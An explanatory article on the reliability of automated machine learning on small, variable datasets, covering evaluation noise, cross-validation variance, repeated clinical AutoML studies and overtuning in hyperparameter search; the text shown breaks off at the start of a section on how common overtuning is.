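# Reliability of automated machine learning on small, highly variable datasets

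## What does automated machine learning do, and why are small, variable datasets hard for it?

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that builds a predictive model by search. A person supplies a dataset and specifies what to predict. The software tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and model settings, scores each one, and returns the one with the best score. *A literature review on automated machine learning* (Alcobaça and de Carvalho, 2025) describes the aim as automating the whole process so that more people can use machine learning.

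They trace the idea to 1976, when John Rice asked which algorithm is likely to perform best on a new problem. In 1991 F. E. Ritter used a genetic algorithm to choose a neural network's learning rate and other settings, and it outperformed both specialists' hand tuning and the default values. In 1995 Kohavi and John built what they called a wrapper around a learning algorithm. One component proposed settings, another scored them on repeated splits of the data, and the final model used the best settings. Most AutoML tools still work roughly this way.

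Automated machine learning is less reliable on small, variable datasets because the scores it uses to compare candidate models are less accurate. With a million examples, a candidate's score is close to its true performance, and the best-scoring candidate is usually a good one. But when there are only a hundred examples and they differ a lot from one another, the score depends heavily on which examples were used to compute it, so a search that always keeps the highest-scoring candidate can choose one that scored well by chance.

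### One search on 100 patients

Suppose a table has 100 rows, one per patient, and the task is to predict the last column, which records whether the patient returned to hospital within a year, from the measurements in the other columns. A pipeline is the full sequence of steps from raw table to prediction, which here means filling in missing values, selecting columns, and fitting a model with particular settings. Specialists call these settings hyperparameters to distinguish them from the numbers a model learns from the data. If the software can choose among 3 ways of filling gaps, 4 ways of selecting columns, 5 types of model and 20 combinations of settings for each type, there are 3 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 1,200 configurations, or candidate pipelines with every choice fixed. Real search spaces are far larger, because many settings can take any value in a range. Wang (2024) calls the joint choice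 of algorithm and settings the most general AutoML problem in *Automated machine learning for dynamic energy management using time-series data*.

Before the search starts, someone sets 20 patients aside as the test set. The other 80 have to do two jobs, fitting the models and comparing them. There are two common ways to divide the work:

- A holdout is a single split, say 60 patients for training and 20 for scoring.
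- Cross-validation repeats the split so that different patients take turns in the scoring part. In the five-fold version the software cuts the 80 patients into five parts of 16, trains on four parts, scores on the fifth, and goes round until each part has had its turn.

The average over the turns is the validation score. Measured as an error, where lower is better, a configuration λ gets

$$\widehat{\text{val}}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L\left(A_\lambda, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

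where k is the number of parts, A is the learning algorithm with the settings in λ, and L is its error on part i after training on the rest.

The search itself is a short loop, which Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, write down exactly. The software evaluates configurations λ₁, λ₂, … up to a budget of T, and after each step t it holds on to the best one so far, the incumbent:

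$$\lambda_t^* = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_t\}} \widehat{\text{val}}(\lambda)$$

The goal is a low true error, which is the average error on new patients from the same population, but the loop cannot measure it. Because the loop always keeps the configuration with the lowest validation error so far, the incumbent's validation error can only fall or stay level as the search goes on, while its true error can rise. Schneider and colleagues call it overtuning when the search ends on a configuration with a higher true error than an earlier incumbent.

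Suppose the first configuration is right on 57 of the 80 patients (71%) and a later one on 61. After 200 tries, the incumbent is right on 68 (85%). The software trained each model behind that score on only 64 patients, so it now trains the winning configuration once more on all 80, a step called the final refit. The refitted model is right on 15 of the 20 patients in the test set, for a test score of 75%.

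The 85% probably overstates performance, because the search chose this configuration for its high score. The 75% doesn't have this bias, as long as nobody uses it to choose anything. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical guide to research in that field, therefore advises setting the search budget beforehand, recording every candidate, including the failed ones, and running the test once. If the user searches again because the test score was disappointing, those 20 patients become validation data.

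The guide also advises recording the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as how patients are split between parts of the dataset, the starting weights of a neural network, and the order in which the search tries candidate models. With a different seed, the search may select a different model.

### How the software picks the next candidate

Trying all 1,200 configurations with five-fold cross-validation means 6,000 rounds of training, which is feasible for a simple model but impractical for a large neural network. No formula links a configuration to its score, so *Bayesian Optimization for Simultaneous Selection of Machine Learning Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2025) treats the problem, as is usual, as a black box that takes a configuration and returns a score.

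Random search chooses configurations without using the results of earlier ones. It tends to beat a regular grid when there are many settings and only a few matter. Wang illustrates this with nine evaluations of two settings, one of them nearly irrelevant. Nine random draws test nine values of the important setting, compared with three for a three-by-three grid.

Bayesian search uses the scores it has already collected to fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the score of any untried configuration and the uncertainty of that prediction. A second function then picks the next configuration, balancing the use of configurations with good predicted scores against the exploration of regions where predictions are uncertain. A Gaussian process, a common surrogate, suits continuous settings but is harder to use with choices such as "which type of model". Tree-based surrogates, evolutionary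 methods and random search can handle any search space, according to *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection* (2025).

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. It combines parts of the better ones (crossover), makes small random changes (mutation), scores the offspring on a measure called fitness, and drops those that score poorly. TPOT, an early tool of this kind, starts with 100 random pipelines and selects the top 20 for the next generation by cross-validation score and size (Nikitin, Pinchuk and colleagues, 2023, *Integration of Evolutionary Automated Machine Learning with Structural Sensitivity Analysis*). TPOT can build branching, tree-like pipelines, whereas the Bayesian tool auto-sklearn fills in a fixed structure of several data preparation steps, one step that transforms the columns, and one model. The more flexible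 structure can fit a task more closely, but Nikitin and colleagues warn that it can also become needlessly complicated, especially under a generous time limit.

Random search uses the scores only to pick the best candidate at the end, while Bayesian and evolutionary searches also use them to decide where to look next. This difference matters a good deal for small datasets, because a misleading score can misdirect the search as well as the final choice.

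Architecture search applies the same methods to the structure of a neural network. It chooses the layers and the connections between them, whereas tuning a ready-made network only adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman (2022), in *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search*, searched for networks that outline organs on medical scans. Each network is a chain of 12 cells. For every cell, the search chooses whether to shrink the image, enlarge it or leave its size alone, and picks one of five block types, one of which is an empty placeholder. That gives 3¹² × 5¹², or about 130 trillion, possible codes, though some of them describe impossible networks that the software has to repair. Training one network took about two minutes, and the largest budget was 3,000 trainings, or about 100 hours on a graphics processor. Scoring each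 candidate more carefully, with five-fold cross-validation, takes five trainings, so the same budget covers 600 candidates instead of 3,000.

### What 100 examples can tell apart

Suppose a model is right for 80% of all the patients it could ever meet. Its score on n randomly drawn patients will scatter around 80%, and the typical size of the scatter, the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

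| Examples used for scoring | Standard error (percentage points) | Rough range of 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 62–98% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 72–88% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 77–83% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 79–81% |

A hundred times more data makes performance estimates ten times more precise. Late in a search, the leading configurations may differ by only a point or two. A dataset of 10,000 examples is usually large enough to detect that difference, but a dataset of 100 is not.

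Comparing two configurations is a little easier than the table suggests, because both are tested on the same patients and some of the chance variation in their scores cancels out. But if two models disagree on 10 patients out of 100, the standard error of the difference between their scores is still about 3 points, so a model that is truly 2 points better will often tie with the other or score lower.

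The formula also treats the model as fixed, but in a search the model changes with the patients it trained on and with the seed. Evaluation noise is the part of a score that comes from the split and the seed rather than from the quality of the configuration.

Test scores have the same problem. The score of 15 out of 20 in the example above is compatible with a true accuracy of 60% or 90%. Dushatskiy and colleagues did not set aside a test subset because they judged that a single one from such a small dataset might not be informative enough. Instead, they retrained the winning networks from scratch and scored them by cross-validation, with splits and seeds that the search had not used. This removes the luck of a particular split or seed, but not that of the particular scans, which are the same ones that guided the search.

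Setting aside more patients for scoring would make the score more stable but leave fewer patients for training. Knauer, Grimm and Rodner (2024) note in *PMLBmini* that complex models easily overfit a small training set, and that the subsets used in cross-validation can become too small to represent either the dataset or the population it came from. Tuning may then fail to improve a model, or even make it worse.

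### Three meanings of "variable"

People call a dataset variable for at least three different reasons, and the remedies differ.

The examples themselves may vary widely. Suppose 6 of the 100 patients have an unusual form of the disease. A random holdout of 20 patients will contain none of the six about a quarter of the time, and failing on all such patients then won't lower a configuration's score. Other splits will contain three or four of them, and the same configuration will score much lower. The labels here are correct and the patients all come from one population, but 100 patients are too few to cover that population evenly. More patients would help, and so would averaging over more splits, up to a point.

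The labels may be unreliable. If a tenth of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a flawless model will score about 90%. Systematic mistakes are worse because, as Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) point out in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, the score then measures agreement with whoever or whatever produced the labels, however many times the data are split. Unreliable labels are a current problem in medical imaging. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a collection of ten tasks in which software has to outline organs or tumours, relied on a single human rater for its labels. Antonelli, Reinke and colleagues (2022) note in *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* that experts often disagree about where a pancreatic or colon tumour ends. Dushatskiy and colleagues took their 32 prostate scans from this collection and dropped two because the labels looked inconsistent with the rest.

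The data may also come in groups, sets of examples that share a source such as a hospital or a machine. PROMISE12, a public set of 50 prostate scans, comes from four hospitals. For this set, *Collaborative Learning for Annotation-Efficient Volumetric MR Image Segmentation* (2023) lists scanners from two manufacturers, magnets of two strengths and pixel sizes from 0.25 to 0.75 mm. An ordinary random split puts scans from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, so the score is a poor guide to how well the model would do at a fifth hospital.

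A dataset can easily have all three problems at once, and small size makes each of them harder to notice. *Lifelong nnU-Net*, a framework for training segmentation models on one source after another, uses prostate scans from four sources, with 13, 19, 30 and 32 cases. With 13 cases, it is hard to tell whether a hospital's scans differ in general or only a few of its patients are unusual.

### How common such datasets are

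Dushatskiy and colleagues had 30 prostate scans left after the two removals. The Decathlon's heart task has 30 scans, 20 for training and 10 for testing, and its spleen task has 61. Text datasets are also small when experts have to produce them. Eve and colleagues list ACI-Bench, a medical benchmark of 207 dialogues that other papers have cited 237 times. Eve and colleagues also looked at OpenML, a public repository of datasets, in November 2026. More than half of the most-used 20% of its datasets had fewer than 1,000 rows.

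Ordinary tables are often smaller still. Knauer and colleagues cite GitTables, a corpus of a million tables from the code-sharing site GitHub, where the average table has 142 rows. Small datasets are hard to avoid in clinical work because some conditions are rare and some patients never return for follow-up.

The AutoML Benchmark, which researchers use to compare AutoML tools, contains 104 datasets, but only two have 500 rows or fewer, according to the PMLBmini paper. A good result on it therefore gives almost no evidence about how a tool behaves on a table of 100 patients. The paper's own benchmark suite, PMLBmini, aims to fill this gap with 44 datasets of between 32 and 500 rows.

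## How much do results change from run to run, and how is that measured?

Two runs of the same AutoML tool on the same 100 patients can return different models with different scores. At least five things can differ between the runs:

- **The data split.** Different patients end up in the training, validation and test parts.
- **The network's starting weights.** Training a neural network begins from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to different final networks.
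- **The order of the training data.** A network learns from a few examples at a time, and the order in which they arrive affects the result.
- **The search's own seed.** A random search draws other configurations, and an evolutionary search starts from another population and makes other mutations.
- **The time limit.** Many tools stop after a set number of minutes. A faster machine gets through more candidates in that time and may end with a different winner, even with the same seed.

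Fixing every seed still leaves some variation. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep-Learning Software Systems* that deep-learning libraries add differences through parallel computation and rounding.

### How large each source is

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured each source of variation separately. Of their five tasks, two used images, two used text, and one predicted which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained the model 200 times, changing that source and holding the others fixed. To vary the data, they drew each training set at random with replacement from the available examples and tested on the examples left out.

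Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the data. On the classification tasks, the standard deviation from resampling was close to the standard error √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test examples, so the limited size of the test set explains most of this variation.

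They also repeated the search itself, running random search, Bayesian search and a grid search with slightly shifted ranges 20 times each. Each search tried up to 200 configurations, with everything else fixed. On average, this produced about as much variance as changing the starting weights. At the time, researchers who repeated anything usually repeated only the training, with new starting weights.

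The contributions of the different sources of randomness don't add up to the total variance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that image classifiers trained for 64 passes over the data had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.160 percentage points when the starting weights, data order and random image alterations all changed, and 0.158 when only the starting weights changed. After a single pass, changing one source gave 25–40% less variance than changing all three. So after long training, fixing two of the three seeds makes the results hardly any more repeatable.

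On smaller datasets, scores often vary as much between random seeds as between models. *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization* (2026) reports an example from the Pima diabetes data, using macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and weights both classes equally. Logistic regression averaged 0.671, and three methods that combine many decision trees averaged 0.645 to 0.659. Logistic regression's lead was no larger than the standard deviations between seeds, which were 0.022 to 0.026.

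### The variance of an average over K splits

The usual remedy is to score on several splits and average. Suppose the software makes K random splits independently of one another, each time holding out the same share of the patients, and E₁, …, E_K are the scores. The variance of their average is

$$\text{Var}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}E_k\right] = \frac{1}{K^2}\left[\sum_{k}\text{Var}(E_k) + \sum_{i \neq j}\text{Cov}(E_i, E_j)\right]$$

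The first sum has K terms, all equal to σ². The second has K(K−1) terms, all equal to τ. This gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

Here σ² is the variance that the score from a single split would have if someone collected a new dataset of the same size each time, split it once and trained once. τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits of the same dataset. Both splits use the same 100 patients, so if those patients happen to be unusually easy to predict, both scores will tend to be high.

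As K grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches τ. More splits can't reduce the variance below τ, because they add no new patients.

Nobody can observe τ directly from one dataset. Nadeau and Bengio proposed an approximation in 2003: τ is roughly σ² times the share of the data held out. With 20% held out, τ ≈ 0.2σ², and five splits give

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{5} + \frac{4}{5}\times 0.2\sigma^2 = 0.36\sigma^2$$

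The variance cannot fall below 0.2σ². The table below shows this for a dataset of 100 patients with 20 held out, where a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 8.9 percentage points on a single split.

| Splits | Variance of the average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | 8.9 |
| 5 | 0.36σ² | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.24σ² | 4.4 |
| No limit | 0.20σ² | 4.0 |

The last figure is the standard error of a single test on 100 patients. Under this approximation, repeating the split indefinitely would reduce the standard error only to that of testing once on the whole dataset, and the first five splits provide most of that reduction.

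People often calculate error bars by dividing the standard deviation of the K scores by √K, as if the splits were independent datasets. This leaves out τ, which makes the error bar about five times too small with 100 splits and 20% held out.

### Why further splits help more than expected

In 2026 Eve and colleagues tested how well the approximation holds and found that it underestimates the value of further splits for many models. They express the benefit of averaging over K splits as a sample gain, which is how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. If 20 splits have a sample gain of 5, their average score with 20 test patients per split is as precise as the score from one split with 100 test patients.

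Measuring this requires knowing each model's true error. Eve and colleagues estimated it by cutting small datasets out of very large ones and testing each model on the remaining examples. They subtracted this estimate from the test error, so the sample gain covers only the luck of which examples were in the test part and excludes differences in how good the trained models were.

| Data and model | Gain after 20 splits | Gain after 200 splits |
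|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the approximation | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Simulated data, ridge regression (a linear model) | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Simulated data, ExtraTrees (an average of many decision trees) | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Simulated data, small neural network | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Simulated data, linear model on random features | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| Tissue images, four neural networks | 7.6–11.1 | not measured |
| Yelp reviews, three language models | 6.1–11.1 | not measured |

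The simulated and Yelp training sets had 1,000 examples each, and the image sets had 400. The figures for real data come from 50 repetitions and are less certain. The highest gain on the images was 11.1, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 16.7.

The approximation fits ridge regression and ExtraTrees well because their errors hardly change with the training set. Two ridge regressions trained on different splits make nearly the same mistakes on a patient whom both held out, so averaging them helps little. Two neural networks make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel in the average. Eve and colleagues measure this overlap with redundancy, which is the correlation between two models' errors on the examples both held out, multiplied by the share of data held out. Users can compute it after three splits, and a high value means that more splits will probably add little. Across 663 simulated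 set-ups, redundancy had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the gain.

The benefit persists on very small datasets. In the simulation, 20 splits gave gains between 2.2 and 10.5 with 5 to 100 training examples, and the lowest gains came with 5 or 10 examples. Going from 5 splits to 20 still increased the gain for every model.

Retraining with new seeds on one fixed split is a poor substitute for using new splits. With 100 training examples, 20 retrainings of the neural network on the same split had a gain of 2.1, compared with 6.7 for 20 new splits. Retraining had no gain for ridge regression because its training has no randomness.

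All this makes a procedure's score more precise, but the user ends up with one model, which may be better or worse than the procedure's average. The calculation also assumes that future patients come from the same population as the 100 in the table.

### Repeating the search

If an AutoML search runs once and the software then retrains its winning configuration on 100 new splits, all 100 scores depend on how well that one search happened to go. Bouthillier and colleagues show that the variance then has the same form as above, so extra splits can't reduce it below a certain level. Nested cross-validation avoids this by running a new search inside every split, using only that split's training data.

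The obstacle is cost. If each search tries T configurations, k complete repetitions take about k × T trainings, while searching once and retraining k times takes about k + T. In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 complete repetitions took 1,070 hours and the cheaper method took 21. How good the cheaper method was depended on what changed between the retrainings:

- With new starting weights only, 100 retrainings were never worth more than about 2 complete repetitions.
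- With new data splits only, they were worth between 2 and 10, depending on the task.
- With everything except the search changing, they were worth between 2 and 100.

For a small table, however, the search can be quick. A tool that needs 100 seconds per search can repeat it on 100 splits in under three hours. The architecture search on prostate scans described earlier took about 100 hours for a single run at its largest budget, so 100 repetitions would take more than a year on one graphics processor.

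### Clinical models built 100 times

Two studies from the University Hospital in Münster repeated the whole process 100 times on datasets about the size discussed here. Both used H2O AutoML, an open-source tool, to make predictions about brain tumours from MRI measurements. They report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

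In *Use Test of Automated Machine Learning in Cancer Diagnostics*, Musigmann, Nacul and colleagues (2023) used data from 124 patients with glioma, a brain tumour, to predict whether the tumour had a mutation in the IDH genes and, separately, whether it had lost the ATRX protein. They repeated the training and testing 100 times, each time with a new split into 100 training and 24 test patients. In *Testing the applicability and performance of Auto ML for potential applications*, Musigmann, Akkurt and colleagues (2022) used data from 138 patients with meningioma, another brain tumour, to predict whether surgeons would be able to remove it completely. They tested every method on the same 100 splits, each with 111 training and 27 test patients.

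| Task | Method | Mean AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | AutoML | 0.740 | 0.504–0.933 |
| IDH mutation | Lasso regression | 0.724 | 0.489–0.925 |
| ATRX loss | AutoML | 0.781 | 0.556–0.911 |
| ATRX loss | Lasso regression | 0.774 | 0.545–0.919 |
| Complete removal | AutoML | 0.849 | 0.675–0.978 |
| Complete removal | Neural network | 0.879 | 0.716–0.984 |
| Complete removal | Logistic regression | 0.900 | 0.786–0.976 |

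The papers call these 95% confidence intervals, but the intervals are so wide that they must show the spread of single rounds, not how precisely the mean was estimated. A team that split the glioma data only once could have found AutoML either nearly useless or excellent for IDH mutations, depending on the split.

Other measures varied even more. Only about six of the 27 meningioma test patients had a tumour that surgeons could not remove completely. AutoML identified 58% of these patients on average, with an interval from 17% to 100%, or from one of the six patients to all six.

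On the glioma tasks, the differences between AutoML and lasso regression, a linear model that drops weak predictors, are tiny compared with this spread. The meningioma result is more informative because logistic regression led by 0.05 on average and every method used the same splits. The overlap between the intervals therefore makes the difference look less certain than it is. However, all 100 rounds used the same 138 patients, so the lead might not hold in another group.

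Both studies also used test scores to make some choices, so the reported means are somewhat optimistic. The meningioma researchers chose the number of input columns for each method based on its average test AUC. The glioma researchers compared model families on the test data and then restricted AutoML to the best one. The ATRX score in the table therefore comes from AutoML with human help.

### A stable score and a stable choice of pipeline

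When the glioma researchers let AutoML choose freely among model families, it picked deep learning almost every time for ATRX. But on the test patients, deep-learning models and combinations of several models performed worst, and linear models performed best. For IDH mutations, AutoML mostly chose gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Gradient boosting also performed best on the test data.

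A search can repeatedly make the same bad choice. If scoring on 100 patients systematically favours flexible models, the bias will show up only in a comparison with test scores, not in reruns with new splits and seeds. Musigmann and colleagues attribute deep learning's poor results partly to the small number of patients.

The choice was less stable for meningioma. When Musigmann and colleagues allowed only one input column, AutoML picked a neural network in 62 of 100 rounds. With more columns, it mostly picked gradient boosting, and it picked linear models more often as the number of columns grew. These counts understate the variation, because two gradient-boosting models can use different columns and settings.

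Automated machine learning can choose different pipelines from run to run and still get similar scores if several pipelines are about equally good. The change in pipeline matters for some uses, such as when a doctor wants to know which measurements predict the outcome. It can also matter to individual patients, because two models that are each right on 80 of 100 patients can disagree on as many as 40 of them.

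*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) measures how much each prediction varies when the seed changes but the data stay fixed. An algorithm counts as stable if this variation is small enough for every test case. The paper shows that bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data, can make any algorithm stable if its predictions stay within fixed limits. In architecture search, researchers more often check whether two seeds rank the candidate networks in the same order.

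Few comparisons of AutoML tools measure stability. Truong, Walters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automated Machine Learning*, ran each of seven tools ten times on the same data, for ten minutes each time. The scores of H2O AutoML and another tool, Ludwig, barely changed, while those of TPOT and auto-sklearn were somewhat unstable when the task was to predict a number. Ludwig's stability was not a sign of quality, because its scores were far from those of the other tools.

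The time limit may explain part of the difference. In a separate test by Truong and colleagues, H2O AutoML usually came close to its best result within about 15 minutes, while auto-sklearn needed two to three hours. A ten-minute run would therefore stop auto-sklearn mid-search. The repeated runs used one dataset per type of task, each with 10,000 to 50,000 rows, so they are weak evidence for tables of 100 rows.

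### Adding data does not always reduce the variation

The formulas above suggest that results should become steadily more repeatable as a dataset grows. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, found exceptions. They trained neural networks to predict a number on six datasets, using nine training-set sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples. At each size they drew 50 different training sets and measured how much the test score varied.

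For two of the four methods in their main analysis, the variance peaked at an intermediate number of examples on several real datasets. On bike-rental data from Seoul, the peak for a single network was at 100 examples. At that size, the typical error from using a single run to estimate the 50-run average was 94% of that average, and only 6% of runs came within 10% of it. On a robot-arm dataset, the peak was at 500 examples, and it stayed there when the researchers used only 20 or 30 of the repetitions.

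The two methods with peaks train a network to predict both a value and its own uncertainty about that value. The training objective seems to be a large part of the cause, because when Zhan and colleagues replaced it with a modified version, the variance fell smoothly on all three datasets they tested. They saw no peaks in classification tasks, and all the networks had the same small two-layer design. Most AutoML searches on small tables probably won't have this problem, but it shows that a user can't infer the variation from the number of rows.

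*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) gives similar evidence about test set size. It adapted an image model to new tasks from a few examples each, using three seeds per dataset. The standard deviation between seeds averaged 28% of the mean score and ranged from 12% to 43%. Variation was lowest on the dataset with the smallest test set (34 images) and among the highest on the one with the largest (500 images). Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation on any one dataset, so this ordering is uncertain, but the average is large enough to make a single run unreliable.

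### What a report of results should state

A reader can judge an AutoML result only if the report says how the researchers repeated it. "AUC 0.74" could come from one lucky split or from 100 complete rebuilds. A useful report gives:

- the number of splits and the number of seeds, stated separately, because 20 seeds on one split reveal little about the luck of that split
- whether the search ran again for every split, or ran once and supplied one configuration for all of them
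- the time limit, the hardware and the number of configurations the search tried
- how often each type of pipeline won
- the full spread of scores, including the worst runs.

The worst runs matter because an average or a single score can hide occasional failures. Eve and colleagues compared the language models BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, each trained on 3,000 reviews. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on most single splits, but it sometimes failed to learn, which pulled its average below BERT's. BERT came out ahead in only 24% of repetitions when they used a single split, and in 56% when they averaged over 20 splits.

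To compare two methods, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend reporting the share of paired runs in which one beats the other. They count a method as better if the confidence interval for that share is entirely above 50% and extends past 75%. In their simulations with 50 splits, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements and gave a false positive about 5% of the time. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements and gave a false positive about 10% of the time.

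## Why can searching longer give a worse model?

Every extra configuration a search tries is another chance for a mediocre one to score well by luck. This inflates the winning score and can make the search replace a good configuration with a worse one.

### The best of 50 equal configurations

Suppose 50 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the software scores each of them on 100 examples. Each score then has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the luckiest of the 50 will on average be 2.25 standard errors too high. The winning score will therefore be about

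$$80 + 2.25 \times 4.0 = 89\%$$

In practice, the software usually scores every configuration on the same examples, so the errors are correlated. Only the part of the error that differs between configurations can help one of them beat the others. If ρ is the correlation between two configurations' errors, this part makes up a share 1 − ρ of the variance, and the average winning score is

$$p + m_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

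where p is the true accuracy, σ is the standard error, and m_K is the average largest value among K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (2.25 for K = 50). With a correlation of 0.8, this gives

$$80 + 2.25 \times 4.0 \times \sqrt{0.2} = 84\%$$

In this example, a correlation of 0.8 means that exactly one of two configurations is right on about 6 of the 100 examples.

| Configurations tried | 100 examples, independent errors | 100 examples, correlation 0.8 | 1,000 examples, correlation 0.8 |
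|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.2% | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| 50 | 89.0% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 92.1% | 85.4% | 81.7% |

The inflation grows slowly as the search gets longer. At a correlation of 0.8, trying 50 configurations on 100 examples inflates the score by 4.0 points. Trying ten times as many configurations adds 1.4 points, while having ten times as many examples reduces the inflation to 1.3 points.

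The effect is easiest to see in data with no signal, where no model can do better than guessing. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) cite several experiments on such data in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, in which the selected configuration appeared to predict much better than chance. They also point out that people search by hand without realising it. A researcher who tries three ways of filling in missing values and keeps the one with the best score has run a small search, and may not report it.

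### When an inflated score does harm

In the example above, luck makes the score misleading but doesn't lead the search to a worse model, because all 50 configurations are equally good. Inflated scores also don't affect the choice when the configurations differ, as long as the scores still rank them correctly. Suppose two configurations have validation errors of 0.30 and 0.20 and true errors of 0.40 and 0.35. Both validation errors are too low, and by different amounts, but the search still picks the better configuration.

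Searching longer can give a worse model when luck changes the ranking of the configurations. Suppose the first configuration, perhaps the tool's default, has a true accuracy of 83%, and all the later ones have 80%. The scores come from 100 examples with a correlation of 0.8, as before.

| Configurations tried | Chance that the search keeps the first one | Average true accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|---|
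| 1 | 100% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 57% | 81.7% |
| 50 | 31% | 80.9% |
| 500 | 10% | 80.3% |

The longer this search runs, the worse its model becomes, even though the best validation score keeps rising. Real searches also find configurations that are truly better than the first, so a longer search can still produce a better model if those improvements are large enough compared with the noise.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested how much inflated scores affect rankings. They ran a search over 30 configurations 30 times for each of eight architectures on each of five datasets, training 36,000 image and text models in total. They picked the best configuration from each search once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score raised the average reported accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When they used test scores for every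 architecture, the top-ranked architecture stayed the same on all five datasets, and only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings swapped places. But when they used test scores for one architecture and validation scores for its rivals, that architecture moved up the ranking in 18 of 40 cases.

These rankings are averages over 30 repetitions, on datasets with thousands of examples. Within a single repetition, changing the rule reordered an average of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of architectures, even when the change applied to every architecture. A single search on 100 patients would probably give a less stable ranking.

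### Measuring the damage

Schneider and colleagues use different measures for the inflated score and the worse choice. Meta-overfitting is the gap between the true error of the current incumbent and its validation error:

$$\text{of}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \widehat{\text{val}}(\lambda_t^*)$$

Overtuning is the gap between the true error of the current incumbent and that of the best incumbent so far:

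$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t}\, \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$$

Relative overtuning divides this loss by the largest improvement that the search had achieved over its first configuration:

$$\tilde{\text{ot}}_t = \frac{\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)}{\text{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)}$$

Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 0.25, the best incumbent along the way has 0.20, and the final one has 0.22. Overtuning is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02. The search had reduced the error by 0.05 at its best point, so relative overtuning is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, which means the search lost 40% of that gain. If relative overtuning is 1, the final model is no better than the first configuration, and above 1 it is worse.

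Overtuning can occur only if some incumbent's validation error is wrong, but a wrong validation error doesn't always lead to overtuning. If validation error is off by the same amount for every configuration, there is no overtuning.

A search with overtuning can still be the better choice. Schneider and colleagues compare two search procedures. One tries a single configuration and ends with a true error of 0.35. The other tries ten, reaches 0.20 along the way, and ends at 0.22. Only the longer search has overtuning, but its final model is much better. Relative overtuning can also look alarming when tuning improves the model only slightly, because it is then a small loss divided by a small gain.

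### Early demonstrations

Researchers described the problem long before anyone formally defined it. As Schneider and colleagues recount, Andrew Ng argued in 1997 that the model with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest true error. Ng proposed choosing a model from further down the ranking when the scores were noisy. This worked on noisy artificial data but was sometimes too cautious when there was less noise.

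Cawley and Talbot showed the effect directly in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). They invented a two-class problem, which let them calculate any model's true error, and drew 1,000 samples of 64 examples each. On each sample, they trained a flexible classifier with a separate setting for the influence of each input column, and adjusted the settings step by step to lower the four-fold cross-validation error.

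Averaged over the 1,000 samples, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search. The true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. In one sample they plotted, the rise was much larger. The classifier itself suited the problem. With 4,096 training examples and settings chosen to minimise the true error, it misclassified 12.5% of cases, close to the lowest possible rate of 12.4%.

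Cawley and Talbot explain the result by splitting the error of a validation score g, as an estimate of the true performance G, into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g-G)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[g-G]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(g)$$

The first term is the square of the bias, which is how far the score is off on average, and the second is the variance of the score from one sample to another. A bias that is the same for every configuration leaves the ranking unchanged, but variance can rank the wrong configuration first. They therefore argue that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias when the score is used to choose a model.

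### How common overtuning is

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs to find out how often this happens on real data. The collections contain a validation score and a score on separate test data for each configuration. All the runs used random search or a fixed grid that can be used to simulate random search.

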